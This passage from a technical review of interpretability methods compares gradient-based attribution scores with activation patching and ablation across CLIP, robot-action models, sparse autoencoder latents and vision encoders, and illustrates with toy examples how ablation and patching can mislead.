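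A second experiment tested the same kind of intervention on photographs with text pasted onto them, such as the word "orange", which makes CLIP give the wrong label. With large text, the intervention reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. Intervening on random edges was again much less effective, and intervening on edges deliberately taken from outside the circuit sometimes made the attack more successful.

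### Two robot models, opposite results

How closely the estimates match the measurements can depend heavily on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. Each unit was the self-attention output of a whole layer in the part of the model that generates the movements.

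For the matched input, they kept the camera images the same and changed the instruction. They replaced nouns or verbs with synonyms or more general words, swapped directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then correlated the two kinds of score across layers and types of change.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
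|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without swapped directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient estimate could replace the measurement for almost any purpose in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 it gave practically no information about the order of the effects. The p-values imply that the correlations for π0.5 come from 63 pairs, probably nine layers under seven kinds of change. With so few pairs, the true rank correlation could be as high as about 0.34, which is still far too low to rely on.

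The worst errors in π0.5 came from swapped directions. In four layers, the estimated effect was positive, at 0.0002 to 0.0013, while patching gave a negative effect of roughly 0.05 to 0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that a threshold or saturation caused these errors. Leaving these cases out raises the rank correlation only to 0.251, so they don't fully explain the low correlation.

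GR00T N1.7 receives the instruction through separate attention layers, while π0.5 shares its attention with the model that reads the images and text. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the study can't establish which difference matters. Whole layers are also the kind of large unit for which linear estimates did worst in language models. Since the images never changed, these results don't measure how well the method ranks units that respond to an image. They do show that a good correlation on one model doesn't remove the need to test the next.

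### Discovery scores for latents

People often choose sparse autoencoder latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, without using gradients or ablation. PatchSAE's activity counts are one example. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such scores predict the effect of changing a latent. They used only language models, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

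In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. A gradient estimate closely matched both results. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so the overall results matter more. When zeroing a single latent had any effect, the gradient estimate correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe, which regresses the output on the latent's activation.

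Those last figures are worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the probe reads the latent only at the last position in the text. If the latent is never active there, the probe predicts no change, even when removing the latent from earlier words has a clear effect.

Guo and colleagues also prove that more careful statistics can't generally solve the problem. If a layer has two activations, x and y, and y is 0 on every natural input, then the functions F = x and F = x + 5y give the same output on all the data, so every correlation and probe result is the same for both. But adding a latent's direction of (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the first function by 0.6 and the second by 4.6. Observation alone can't distinguish the functions, because natural inputs never move the activations in that direction. The gradient can, because it is computed from the model rather than from the data.

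One of the study's tests was easier for gradient scores to pass because it compared them with the effects of small steps along a latent's direction, and a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. The ablation results are stronger support, as is the finding that latents chosen by gradient score had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The argument about natural inputs applies equally to vision models, but the percentages may differ.

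### Latents from another training run

Even a correct score for a latent applies only to one autoencoder, because training again from a different random seed produces different latents. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) asked whether ablating a latent has the same effect on the model as ablating its closest counterpart in an autoencoder trained from another seed. This study did use vision models, namely DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learns to match images with text.

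Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, two on DINOv2 and one on SigLIP. He paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. He then ablated a latent, separately ablated its partner, and compared the changes in the encoder's final tokens:

error = Σ ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ ‖first change‖².

Two identical changes give an error of 0, and a partner whose removal does nothing gives an error of 1. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change.

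Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners, so pairs are very unlikely to pass by chance. But in the worst setting, nearly nine in ten latents had a partner that did something noticeably different.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because the two latents may be active on different patches. The error at the layer where the ablation takes place is

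1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c measures how well the directions agree, ρ measures how well the activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With directions that agree almost perfectly (c = 0.98), equal sizes (r = 1) and a ρ of 0.7, the error is 0.63, well above the limit. Predicting a pass from this formula was wrong for at most 1.3% of the pairs on the first test images, and it doesn't require running the later layers. A rule based only on the latents' directions and encoder weights was wrong for up to 3.4%.

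The autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images each, and those for DINOv2's middle layer had 552 latents active on an average token. Larger training sets or sparser autoencoders might give more stable latents. The study also sampled latents without ranking them by attribution score, so top-ranked latents may be more or less stable than these shares suggest. Repeating an analysis with a second seed would show whether its top latents have counterparts that do the same thing.

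### When the measurement misleads

All these tests treat the measured effect as the truth, but setting units to zero can create states that no real image produces, as with the ablation ratio. Suppose a unit's activation a is always between 4 and 6, and a later layer adds 10 × ReLU(3 − a) to the logit. This term is zero on every real image, but setting the unit to zero makes it 30. Its gradient is 0 at any normal activation, so the test would record a large error for the gradient score, even though the term never affects the logit on real images.

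Whether that is an error depends on what the score is for, as does the choice of baseline. The 30 matters to someone pruning the unit, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the model labelled a photograph "dog".

Shah and colleagues make the same point about their own ablations. Setting a component's weights to zero shifts later activations away from their usual values rather than removing the component from the model, and the scores predict the effect of that shift. The size of the disturbance varies between models. Ablating 15% of the components lowered accuracy considerably in the ResNets but not in the vision transformer.

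They also tried halving a filter's activations in ResNet-18, a gentler intervention than setting them to zero. The resulting scores were similar to the original ones and could predict the effects of setting filters to zero. The ranking doesn't seem to be a product of extreme values, at least for that model.

Replacing activations with their averages keeps each unit within its range, but the combination can still be unnatural. If two units are always both 0 or both 10, setting them to their averages puts both at 5, a combination no image produces.

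Activation patching uses values from real inputs, but it can also create unnatural combinations of them, particularly when it patches a single direction within a layer. Suppose unit a is 1 on photographs of dogs and −1 on photographs of cats but affects nothing later in the model, while unit b feeds directly into the "dog" logit but is 0 on every photograph. Neither unit helps the model distinguish dogs from cats.

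In this example, a cat photograph has activations (a, b) = (−1, 0) and a dog photograph has (1, 0). Patching only the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the dog photograph into the cat photograph changes the activations to (0, 1) and raises the "dog" logit by 1. Patching both units gives (1, 0) and leaves the logit unchanged. The diagonal patch switched on b because a differed between the photographs, even though the model has no connection from a to b.

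A gradient score wouldn't reveal the mistake. The patch changes the activations by (1, 1) and the gradient is (0, 1), so their dot product is 1, which equals the measured effect. Attribution and patching can therefore agree perfectly on a direction that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Autoencoder latents are directions in activation space, so they are more prone to this problem than complete layers are. In this example, also patching the whole activation vector and checking whether the patched activations resemble any that occur on real images would catch the error.
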